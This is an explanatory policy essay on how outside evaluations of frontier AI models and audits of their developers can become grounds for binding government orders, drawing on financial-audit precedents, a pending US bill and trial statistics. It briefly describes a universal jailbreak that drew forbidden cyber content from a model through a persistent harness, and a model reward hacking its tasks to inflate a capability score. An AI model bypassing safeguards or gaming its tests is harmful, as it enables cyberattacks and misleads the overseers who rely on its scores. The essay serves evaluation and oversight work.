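# How Third-Party AI Evaluation Findings Become Grounds for Binding Government Action

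## What an evaluation finding is, and what makes a government decision binding

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, outsiders test the most capable general-purpose AI models and audit the companies that build them. An outsider is a person or body that is neither the developer nor the authority that might act on the result. Governments run some of these bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR and Apollo Research are independent research organisations, and universities and commercial firms also carry out evaluations. Each evaluator produces a report, which the developer can dispute or ignore. The report alone does not oblige the developer to change anything. That requires a decision by a government body with the right legal power.

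Governments very rarely take binding action on the basis of an evaluation finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two co-authors, Belfer Center, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and counts 1,120 separate findings. It classes 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own public safety frameworks. It documents some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, and binding action in only one case. The count rests on public documents, so it would miss an order that a government kept secret. But even if the true number is several times higher, most adverse findings lead to no binding action.

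### What evaluators do

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) notes that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer definitions. Verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluating means measuring or characterising a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either activity or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records and technology to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

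Most outside work on frontier models has consisted of capability tests, in which the evaluator sets the model tasks and measures how well it does. For instance, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of public models at METR for abilities that could speed up AI research. Current models work through long tasks with tools, so the evaluator also has to choose a "harness", the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and retries, and this choice can decide the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising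 at the highest budget. A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for someone willing to spend more.

Some capability tests measure how much a model helps people. The evaluator asks novices to attempt a task, some with the model and some without, and compares how many in each group succeed.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator plays a user who wants something harmful and checks whether the developer's filters, monitors and blocks stop the attack. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that gets past safeguards across many prompts. It got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had given them. They used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern from one turn to the next and reapplied it. OpenAI rightly cautions that a weak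 attack supports only a narrow claim about resistance to simple prompting, while an attack with an unrealistic budget can make a problem look worse than it is.

Capability findings can be worrying while safeguard findings for the same model are reassuring, because the model may be able to do something dangerous but have safeguards that work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, developers usually assess capabilities first and mitigations afterwards, and third parties have a place at both stages. OpenAI also has outsiders review its testing methods and asks subject experts to try the model on real tasks from their field.

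An audit against a safety framework checks whether a company did what it promised in that framework, which is the document where a developer sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The auditor reads internal records and interviews staff. A similar exercise is the review of a developer's own risk assessment. METR (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR published a review and an updated version, with an appendix on how the two differed.

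A framework audit can only check a developer against the commitments in its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for third-party replication because the developer promised to publish key materials and consult experts but did not commit to letting outsiders reproduce or audit its results. An auditor checking that developer against its own framework could not fault it for the missing replication.

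The depth of an evaluation depends on the evaluator's access. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues thought that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their assessments were one-off snapshots that barely covered how the company governed itself. Some evaluators have since gained more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators with less access, who in some cases had days instead of weeks and often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability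 Evaluations*, warn that such limits can reduce both the rigour of an evaluation and confidence in it. The report an official receives may therefore be based on months of work inside a company or on a hurried week with a public interface.

### Finding, breach, trigger and measure

A finding is a conclusion of fact or professional judgment that an evaluator reaches about a model or its developer. Fact and judgment are often hard to separate. For example, METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw success rate implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then saw that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited shortcuts in the task or the scoring. Disqualifying those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.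 The lower estimate therefore depends on both the record of what the model did in each run and the reviewers' judgment about which runs to disqualify.

A breach is a failure to do what the law requires, and a finding can exist without one. For example, an evaluator may find that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, which is alarming but not a breach if the country has no law against building such a model. A breach can also occur without any evaluator's involvement, as when a developer misses a statutory filing deadline for a harmless model.

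A legal trigger is the condition that a statute sets before an authority may use a given power. For a fine, the trigger is usually a breach. A statute can also make risk the trigger, which lets an authority restrict a model even if its developer has followed every rule. Unless the statute requires the authority to use the power once the trigger is met, it may choose to send a letter instead.

A binding measure is a government decision that the developer must obey under threat of penalty, such as an order, a restriction, a recall or a fine. Solemn language does not make a commitment binding in this sense. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory.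 In December the companies accepted deadlines, which include hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline may face consequences for breaking its word to the president, but the accord itself provides no fine.

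### From a result to an enforced order

Statutes differ in the details, but a finding that ends in a binding measure normally goes through these steps:

1. Result. The evaluator runs the test or audit, records what happened and draws a conclusion.
2. Report to an authority. The evaluator sends in the finding, or the developer does so under a reporting duty, or officials read it in a public report.
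3. The authority's own assessment. Officials examine the method and the data, ask the developer for documents, perhaps commission more tests, and decide whether the facts meet a legal trigger.
4. Notice and hearing. The authority tells the developer what it proposes to do and on what evidence, and the developer answers.
5. Decision. The authority issues a measure with reasons, or closes the file.
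6. Court review. If the developer sues, judges examine whether the authority had the power, followed the procedure and had enough evidence.
7. Enforcement. If the developer still does not comply, the authority collects penalties or asks a court to compel it.

In an emergency, an authority may issue a provisional order and hold the hearing afterwards. The developer may accept the decision without going to court. If it sues, it must often comply while the case is pending, unless the judges suspend the decision.

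The third step, in which officials go over the science themselves, matters even when a respected laboratory has already done it. One reason is that the legislature gave legal power to the authority, and the evaluator has none. Courts have long been hostile to arrangements that blur this distinction. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice annulled a demand for payment from an Italian steelmaker, in part because the responsible European authority had handed discretionary power to private-law bodies in Brussels. Neither case stops an authority from relying on outside experts for facts, as long as it makes the decision itself.

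The evaluator has also usually answered a different question from the one in the statute. A test shows what a particular model did in a particular harness with a particular budget. The statute may require a decision on whether the model poses a serious risk to the public, which also depends on who can get access to it, what safeguards are in place, and what else those people could use. Someone has to decide what the test result implies about that risk, and the developer is entitled to know who decided and why.

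Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An authority that copies a finding also reproduces any leniency caused by that dependence.

To adopt a finding, officials must understand it, weigh it against the developer's objections, and explain in the decision why they accept it. They do not have to repeat the experiment. They may accept only part of the finding, such as the evaluator's counts but not the conclusion drawn from them. If they merely attach the report and sign, the resulting order will be hard to defend in court.

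Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing and public authorities to set and enforce the rules, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary skills. But an authority without those people will also struggle to judge the auditors' work. It still needs some experts of its own, though fewer than a testing laboratory does.

### Three ways the law can use a finding

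The lightest use of a finding is as information, with no legal consequence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers could give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. If the agencies' testers discover that a new model is very good at breaking into one kind of server, the government can hurry to patch its own servers, but it cannot use this scheme to hold back the model.

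A finding can also trigger a duty for the authority to consider acting. For example, a statute could require that, whenever a licensed evaluator reports a severe safeguard failure, the regulator decide within 30 days whether to open a case and publish its reasons if it declines. The regulator could not ignore the report, but it would remain free to decide either way. The qualified alert in the European Union's AI Act, a formal warning from a panel of independent experts to the AI Office, is a similar mechanism.

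The strongest use of an evaluation finding is as proof of a breach. For example, a law might require developers to follow their own published frameworks, and one developer's framework might promise an outside safeguard test before every release. An auditor checks the release records and finds that one model was released without the test. Once the authority has checked and adopted that finding, it has little left to prove. Audits suit this use because they already compare conduct with a rule. A capability test can seldom prove a breach unless the law forbids the capability itself or requires the developer to do something once a model has it.

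### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, a third-party evaluator wants to know whether a developer's frontier model would help an untrained person carry out a hazardous task. Letting people attempt the real task would be dangerous, so the evaluator designs a harmless stand-in. In the trial, 14 of the 40 novices who use the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 40 who work without it. The evaluator concludes that the model gives dangerous help, but the developer disagrees.

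## Who appoints the evaluator and what the evaluator must report

Suppose the evaluator in that case sends its result, 14 successes against 6, to a regulator. Before checking the statistics, an official will want to know who chose the evaluator, who paid it, and whether it had any duty to report. If the developer had hired it under a confidentiality agreement, the regulator might never have seen the result.

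### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires and pays the evaluator. Access can be excellent, because the developer has agreed to the work and can open its internal systems. But the developer also decides whether to hire the evaluator again. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, published by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that AI providers may avoid rigorous auditors and prefer superficial ones. An official should give more weight to a finding that the client's model is dangerous, because the evaluator risked future business by reporting it. A clean result from the same evaluator is much weaker evidence unless the official can inspect the data.

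The state can require evaluators to hold a licence. The developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, but must pick one whose skill and independence the state has checked, and the state can revoke the licence. A licensing law can also give the evaluator a right to see records. If the authority has approved the evaluator's methods in advance, it can give the results more weight, and the developer will find it harder to challenge those methods later. However, evaluators still have a commercial reason to please developers, who can come to favour the most accommodating licence holder.

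An authority can also appoint the evaluator itself and charge the developer for the work. The authority then sets the questions, so the answers are more likely to fit the statute, and a court can enforce access. Results from these evaluations deserve the most weight, but an evaluator hoping for more appointments may tell the authority what it wants to hear.

Academics, journalists, rivals and investors sometimes investigate unasked. The developer cannot fire them, but they often have only the access a customer has. Some also have a stake in the outcome. A short seller, for example, borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and so makes money when investors believe bad news about the company. An authority can seldom base an order on such work alone, but the work may be a good reason to open a case and demand the developer's records.

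Financial supervisors have decades of experience with all four arrangements.

### Section 10A: the auditor who must report its own client

A US listed company chooses and pays its auditor, from firms registered with a public oversight board. In 1995 Congress gave these auditors a duty to report lawbreaking by their clients, in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, now *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code. The duty begins when an auditor comes across information that an illegal act may have occurred. It then has up to four steps:

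1. Management. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely and how it would affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management "as soon as practicable" and makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, also knows.
2. The board. The auditor must report directly to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to depart from its standard opinion or resign.
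3. The SEC, through the company. The company has one business day after the board receives the report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. The SEC, from the auditor. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. It may resign instead of staying on, but it must still send the report.

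If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If the company does not, the auditor must write to the SEC by Wednesday. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it.

The last two deadlines are strict, but everything before them depends on the auditor's judgment. If the auditor accepts management's remedy as adequate, it never has to write to the board. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted only six reports to the SEC from the start of 1996 to 14 December 1999. The SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have been required to report. Three became enforcement cases, and the SEC concluded that the other four had not required a report.

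By 15 May 2003 the total was 29, about four a year, over a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The count comes from GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), as reproduced by Francine (2012), a blogger on the accounting industry. The accountants' professional body said the number was low because companies usually dealt with a problem once the auditor had raised it. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

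A low count could mean that the threat of a report is enough to make boards act, or that auditors accept weak remedies from clients they want to keep. The GAO figures don't show which is true, but the combination of three enforcement cases and only six filed reports is not reassuring. SEC officials said they had investigated all 29 reports, and the SEC describes such reports, which are not public, as an early warning of illegal acts.

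In 2002 Congress tightened the independence rules in the same section. An auditor may not sell bookkeeping, valuation and various other services to a company it audits. The lead partner must step aside after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year.

Section 10A's duty depends on an illegal act, so an AI version would also need to cover findings that reveal a danger but no breach.

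### Section 166: the regulator's "skilled person"

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, lets British financial regulators demand a report on a firm from a "skilled person", who may be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or someone with the right technical skills. The regulator can appoint the person itself or order the firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm and its suppliers must give the skilled person reasonable help, and a court can compel them to.

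*SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* sets out the procedure for these reports at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The FCA normally talks to the firm first, then sends a written notice with the purpose, scope and timetable. It considers whether the proposed person is independent enough of the subject. For example, someone who helped build a computer system may be unsuitable to assess it.

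If the firm appoints the skilled person, its contract must allow and require them to tell the FCA about suspected breaches that could matter to its decisions. The contract must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this, and the FCA can enforce these terms itself. The firm can normally comment on the report before the skilled person submits it. The FCA can ask for the drafts that the firm saw, which would let officials check what changed after the firm's comments. An AI authority should have the same power, since developers often see evaluators' drafts too.

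According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the regulator used the power 31 times that year. It appointed the skilled person itself in 5 cases and left the other 26 to the firms. Eleven different companies did the work, and 12 of the 31 reviews concerned financial crime. The 19 reviews completed during the year cost the firms under review £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records 8 more reviews from April to June 2026, none of which the regulator contracted for directly. The firm therefore usually picks the reviewer, and the regulator's control comes from its approval, the scope and the contract terms. The FCA's guidance suggests appointing directly when the matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one report covers several firms.

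The FCA uses these reports mainly to diagnose, prevent and fix problems. Its guidance says that when it only wants evidence for a possible enforcement case, it prefers to use its own investigators and information powers. But it may still commission a report partly because an authoritative, independent one would be useful in later proceedings. An AI authority could divide the work similarly, by appointing an evaluator to find out whether a safeguard is weak and then using its own power to demand documents to prove that the developer broke a rule.

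### Wirecard: when the warning comes from outside

Wirecard was a German payments company that entered the country's main share index in 2018. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about them in 2015, and in February 2016 short sellers using the name Zatarra published a report accusing the company of links to money laundering. The German financial supervisor, BaFin, investigated the people behind the report for possible market manipulation.

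On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspected forgery at Wirecard's Singapore office. On 18 February BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months, with the support of the EU's securities authority. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation.

In response to the accusations, BaFin asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel in February 2019 to look at Wirecard's figures for the first half of 2018. The panel, a private body that made the first checks of German company accounts, had few staff and had not finished 16 months later, when the company collapsed. In October 2019, the newspaper published documents suggesting that some of Wirecard's reported business was fake, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG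 reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not verify the disputed revenue. On 18 June, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency on 25 June. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

BaFin's mistake was to let the accusers' motives distract it from the accusation. A short seller can profit from a report that is completely true. Whether the accounts are false is a separate question from whether somebody manipulated the market, and a supervisor can assign the two questions to separate teams. The same goes for AI evaluators, whose jailbreak may still work even if a rival funds them or they broke the developer's terms of use to run the test.

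The government ended its agreement with the private panel, and BaFin's president had to leave in early 2021. Most of a new law, the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity, took effect on 1 July 2021. It made BaFin solely responsible for checking listed companies' accounts from 2022 and gave it powers to search premises and seize documents. Listed companies must now change auditor after ten years. The law also raised the cap on auditors' liability for ordinary negligence in these companies' audits from €4 million to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks.

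### The evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would take evaluator liability in the opposite direction. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two roles for outside parties.

One form of evaluation is the yearly compliance audit under section 4(c), which applies to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor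 gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The other job belongs to a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire one. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that mitigation is adequate for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). At least every six months, it must report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot settle the matter privately first. The IVO must also describe any serious limits on its access and refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary of Commerce.

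The bill bans payment tied to results for the compliance auditor but not for the IVO, even though a bonus for a favourable opinion would do more damage with an IVO, whose work calls for more judgment. The Under Secretary could add the same ban for IVOs to the conflict-of-interest rules that section 3(c) requires within 180 days of enactment. Those rules could also limit how long one partner may lead the work for the same developer, as section 10A does.

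To get a licence under section 3(c), an applicant submits a plan covering its tests and methods, its procedure for recommending fixes, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable risk mitigation. Both findings could be difficult. NTIA quotes Anthropic's comment that red-teaming talent resides within private AI labs, so many qualified people will have worked for a developer. No existing test can ensure that a model is safe, so nobody will qualify if the Under Secretary reads "ensure" strictly.

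The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed in its duties under section 5, such as reporting on time.
- A model it verified does not achieve acceptable risk mitigation, or did not in the past.

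The last ground does not require an accident. It does not apply if the IVO identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and the blame lies with the developer for not making them rather than with the IVO's own work.

Section 5(q) shields licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Only people who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of people who are injured or killed, can sue, and only for wilful misconduct. A company that lost billions in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of emergency medical products. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. An IVO that met its obligations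 and followed the government's rules is by definition not liable. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand internal documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

There is a decent argument for giving evaluators some protection from liability. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly as more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and a small testing organisation probably could not insure itself against that. Without protection, only very large firms might take the job.

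### Candour or excessive caution?

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, favours combining competing IVOs with revocable licences because this makes verifiers answer for real-world outcomes. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will start too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system can protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

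An IVO can lose its licence for passing a dangerous model. If it condemns a safe one, it keeps the licence but may lose the client. Because its immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, a developer that lost sales after a mistaken warning could also try to sue it for breach of contract. Section 10A gives auditors better protection, since it covers what they report to the SEC.

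As written, the licence rule encourages candour, because an IVO that describes a weakness and recommends an adequate fix keeps its licence even if the developer does nothing. But the rule also encourages IVOs to add extra warnings to protect their licences. An official who receives a list of 40 "deficiencies" every six months will struggle to tell which matter.

Whether IVOs really become so cautious depends on how often their mistakes come to light. Suppose, using invented figures, that an IVO thinks there is a 10% chance that a safeguard is inadequate. Its licence is worth $50 million, and a warning would annoy the developer and cost the IVO $2 million in lost business. If every failure came to light and cost the IVO its licence, the expected cost of silence would be $5 million, so the IVO would give the warning. If only one failure in ten came to light, the expected cost would fall to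 $500,000, and the IVO would do better to keep quiet. Repeat testing matters because it can bring more failures to light. Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Unless that power is used regularly, I would expect IVOs to be too quiet sooner than too cautious.

The bill also discourages an IVO from admitting its own errors. An IVO must report within seven days when new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the exception that lets it keep its licence does not apply if its own assessment was deficient. An IVO that discovers its own mistake must therefore give the Under Secretary grounds to revoke its licence. A better rule would protect IVOs that correct honest mistakes quickly.

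Compulsory revocation may also be too harsh to use. If only three IVOs exist, an official may avoid making a finding that would eliminate one of them. The bill's list of revocation grounds leaves out intermediate sanctions such as Germany's penalty for EY, which was a fine and a temporary ban on new clients.

### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

Licensing still lets developers choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to end that choice through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still fund the work, but auditors could not win more work by pleasing them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a related proposal for a pooled fund run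 by an independent non-profit, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources.

The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much assignment alone achieved. Smokestack readings are also much easier to recheck than judgments about a frontier model.

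The pool looks affordable. If six developers each had two assessments a year at the FCA's average cost of £2.5 million, it would need about £30 million a year, plus the clearinghouse's own costs. Frontier testing could cost more than a financial review, but a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

Assigning auditors also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. An assigned auditor may know less about a developer's systems than a team that has worked inside the company for months, and frequent rotation would lose that knowledge. Developers would have to show their secrets to people they did not choose. There may also be few qualified auditors to assign. The clearinghouse would need protection from political pressure. The Federation's paper expresses concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal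 agencies, yet it calls for direct government oversight of auditing firms. As long as the fees are optional, a developer that dislikes its auditor can leave. Congress could prevent this by keeping the FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain an IVO and letting the Under Secretary choose which one.

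## Making a test result usable as evidence

Even when nobody disputes how an evaluator got the job, the developer can still challenge the evaluator's work. Lawyers tend to attack the same weak points, so the evaluator can prepare for most objections before it starts testing.

### What the evaluator should do

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for third-party evaluators from nine countries, including the US and the UK, and the European Union. It covers tests that software grades automatically, but most of the advice also suits trials with people. An evaluator that wants an authority to rely on its result should take these steps:

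1. Write the protocol first. The protocol states the claim under test, the tasks, the number of runs or participants, the definition of success and the method of analysis. The evaluator dates it, lodges a copy with someone else (ideally the authority) and records the reason for any later change. Without a dated protocol, the developer will argue that the evaluator tried several analyses and reported the most alarming one.
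2. Identify the system exactly. The record should give the model version, the company that served it, the reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the budget, and whether the safeguards were on. Otherwise the developer will say that its customers use something different.
3. Tune and test on separate tasks. Evaluators normally adjust prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for this tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator that tunes on the final tasks invites the reply that its score would not hold up on new ones.
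4. Keep the raw data. This means every input, output and tool call, the code, the grader's own logs, and the runs that failed or that the evaluator abandoned. If these are missing, nobody can check whether a success was genuine, and the developer will suggest that the evaluator threw away the inconvenient runs.
5. Fix the grading rules and check the graders. Human graders should not know which participants had the model. If an AI model does the grading, people should grade a sample of the same answers for comparison. Without these checks, the developer will blame the result on the graders' expectations.
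6. Report the uncertainty. The evaluator should run each task several times and give a range as well as a score. The developer can dismiss a single number from a single run as luck.
7. Describe the limits on access. The report should list what the evaluator asked for and did not get. The developer may call a hurried test superficial, but that argument is much weaker if the record shows that the developer caused the hurry.
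8. Let a second team repeat the work. A second team can reanalyse the logs fairly cheaply. Running the whole test again costs more, but it can expose mistakes in the original set-up. If nobody has done either, the developer can say that the result comes from one laboratory's error.

Few evaluators can afford to do all of this thoroughly, and the network doesn't say which steps a poorly funded one should prioritize. For legal use, recording the exact version tested and keeping the raw data should probably come first. Others can redo a bad statistical analysis later, but only if the evaluator kept the logs.

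### The arithmetic of the hypothetical case

In the hypothetical trial, 14 of the 40 novices with the model succeeded (35%), against 6 of the 40 without it (15%). The difference is 20 percentage points. The usual formula for its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one trial to the next, gives:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.094

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.5 to 38.5 points. If the evaluator repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval ranges from the model helping one or two novices in every hundred to it helping more than a third of them, which would be a very different problem for a regulator.

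The developer will also ask whether the result could be due to chance. Statisticians answer with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05.

A z-test pools the two groups, giving 20 successes among 80 people, or 25%. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.097. The observed difference is 2.07 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 under a normal distribution.

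Fisher's exact test doesn't use the bell curve. It assumes that the model made no difference, so the same 20 people would have succeeded in either group. If the evaluator shuffled all 80 people into two groups of 40, one group or the other would get 14 or more of those 20 about 7% of the time.

Other textbook choices also change the answer:

| Analysis of the same 80 people | p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test, two-sided | 0.039 |
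| z-test with a correction for whole numbers of people, two-sided | 0.071 |
| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | 0.069 |
| Fisher's exact test, one-sided (asks only whether the model helps) | 0.035 |

Statisticians can defend either the z-test, which is an approximation, or Fisher's test, which is cautious in small trials and misses more real effects. But an evaluator that chooses after seeing the data can get a p-value on whichever side of 0.05 it prefers, and so can the developer's expert. The protocol therefore has to specify the test, whether it is one-sided, and the threshold.

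The result is also fragile. If a reviewer disqualified one of the 14 successes, the z-test's p-value would rise to about 0.07, so the lawyers could spend days disputing one novice's grade.

A larger trial would have helped. If the true success rates are 35% and 15%, a trial with 40 people per group produces a p-value below 0.05 on a two-sided z-test only a little over half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 73 people per group, which the evaluator should have calculated before recruiting anyone.

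The trial data are fair evidence that the model helps, but poor evidence of how much. A p-value of 0.07 on Fisher's test is not by itself a reason for an official to ignore the trial. Whether the evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof.

The p-value also deals only with chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses an older social science framework that distinguishes four kinds of validity. Besides checking the statistics, a reader should ask whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the right ability, and whether the result would hold outside the trial. In the hypothetical case, a few people in the control group might have secretly used another chatbot, which would make the model look less helpful than it is. The harmless stand-in might also be much easier than the hazardous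 task.

Such trials, usually known as human uplift studies, increasingly inform decisions on deployment and governance, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026). US federal guidance on them is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks for comments by 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

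### What goes wrong in AI tests

Under-elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget, as it was in the AISI cyber test. Under-elicitation weakens reassuring findings far more than adverse ones. If a model completes a dangerous task on a small budget, it does not help the developer to point out that a bigger budget would have produced more successes.

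Contamination happens when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But if an authority relied on the 100% score, the developer would probably bring up the lower one.

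Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to grade models on exclusive data. It will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy makes it harder for the developer to check the test, so someone independent needs to see the questions.

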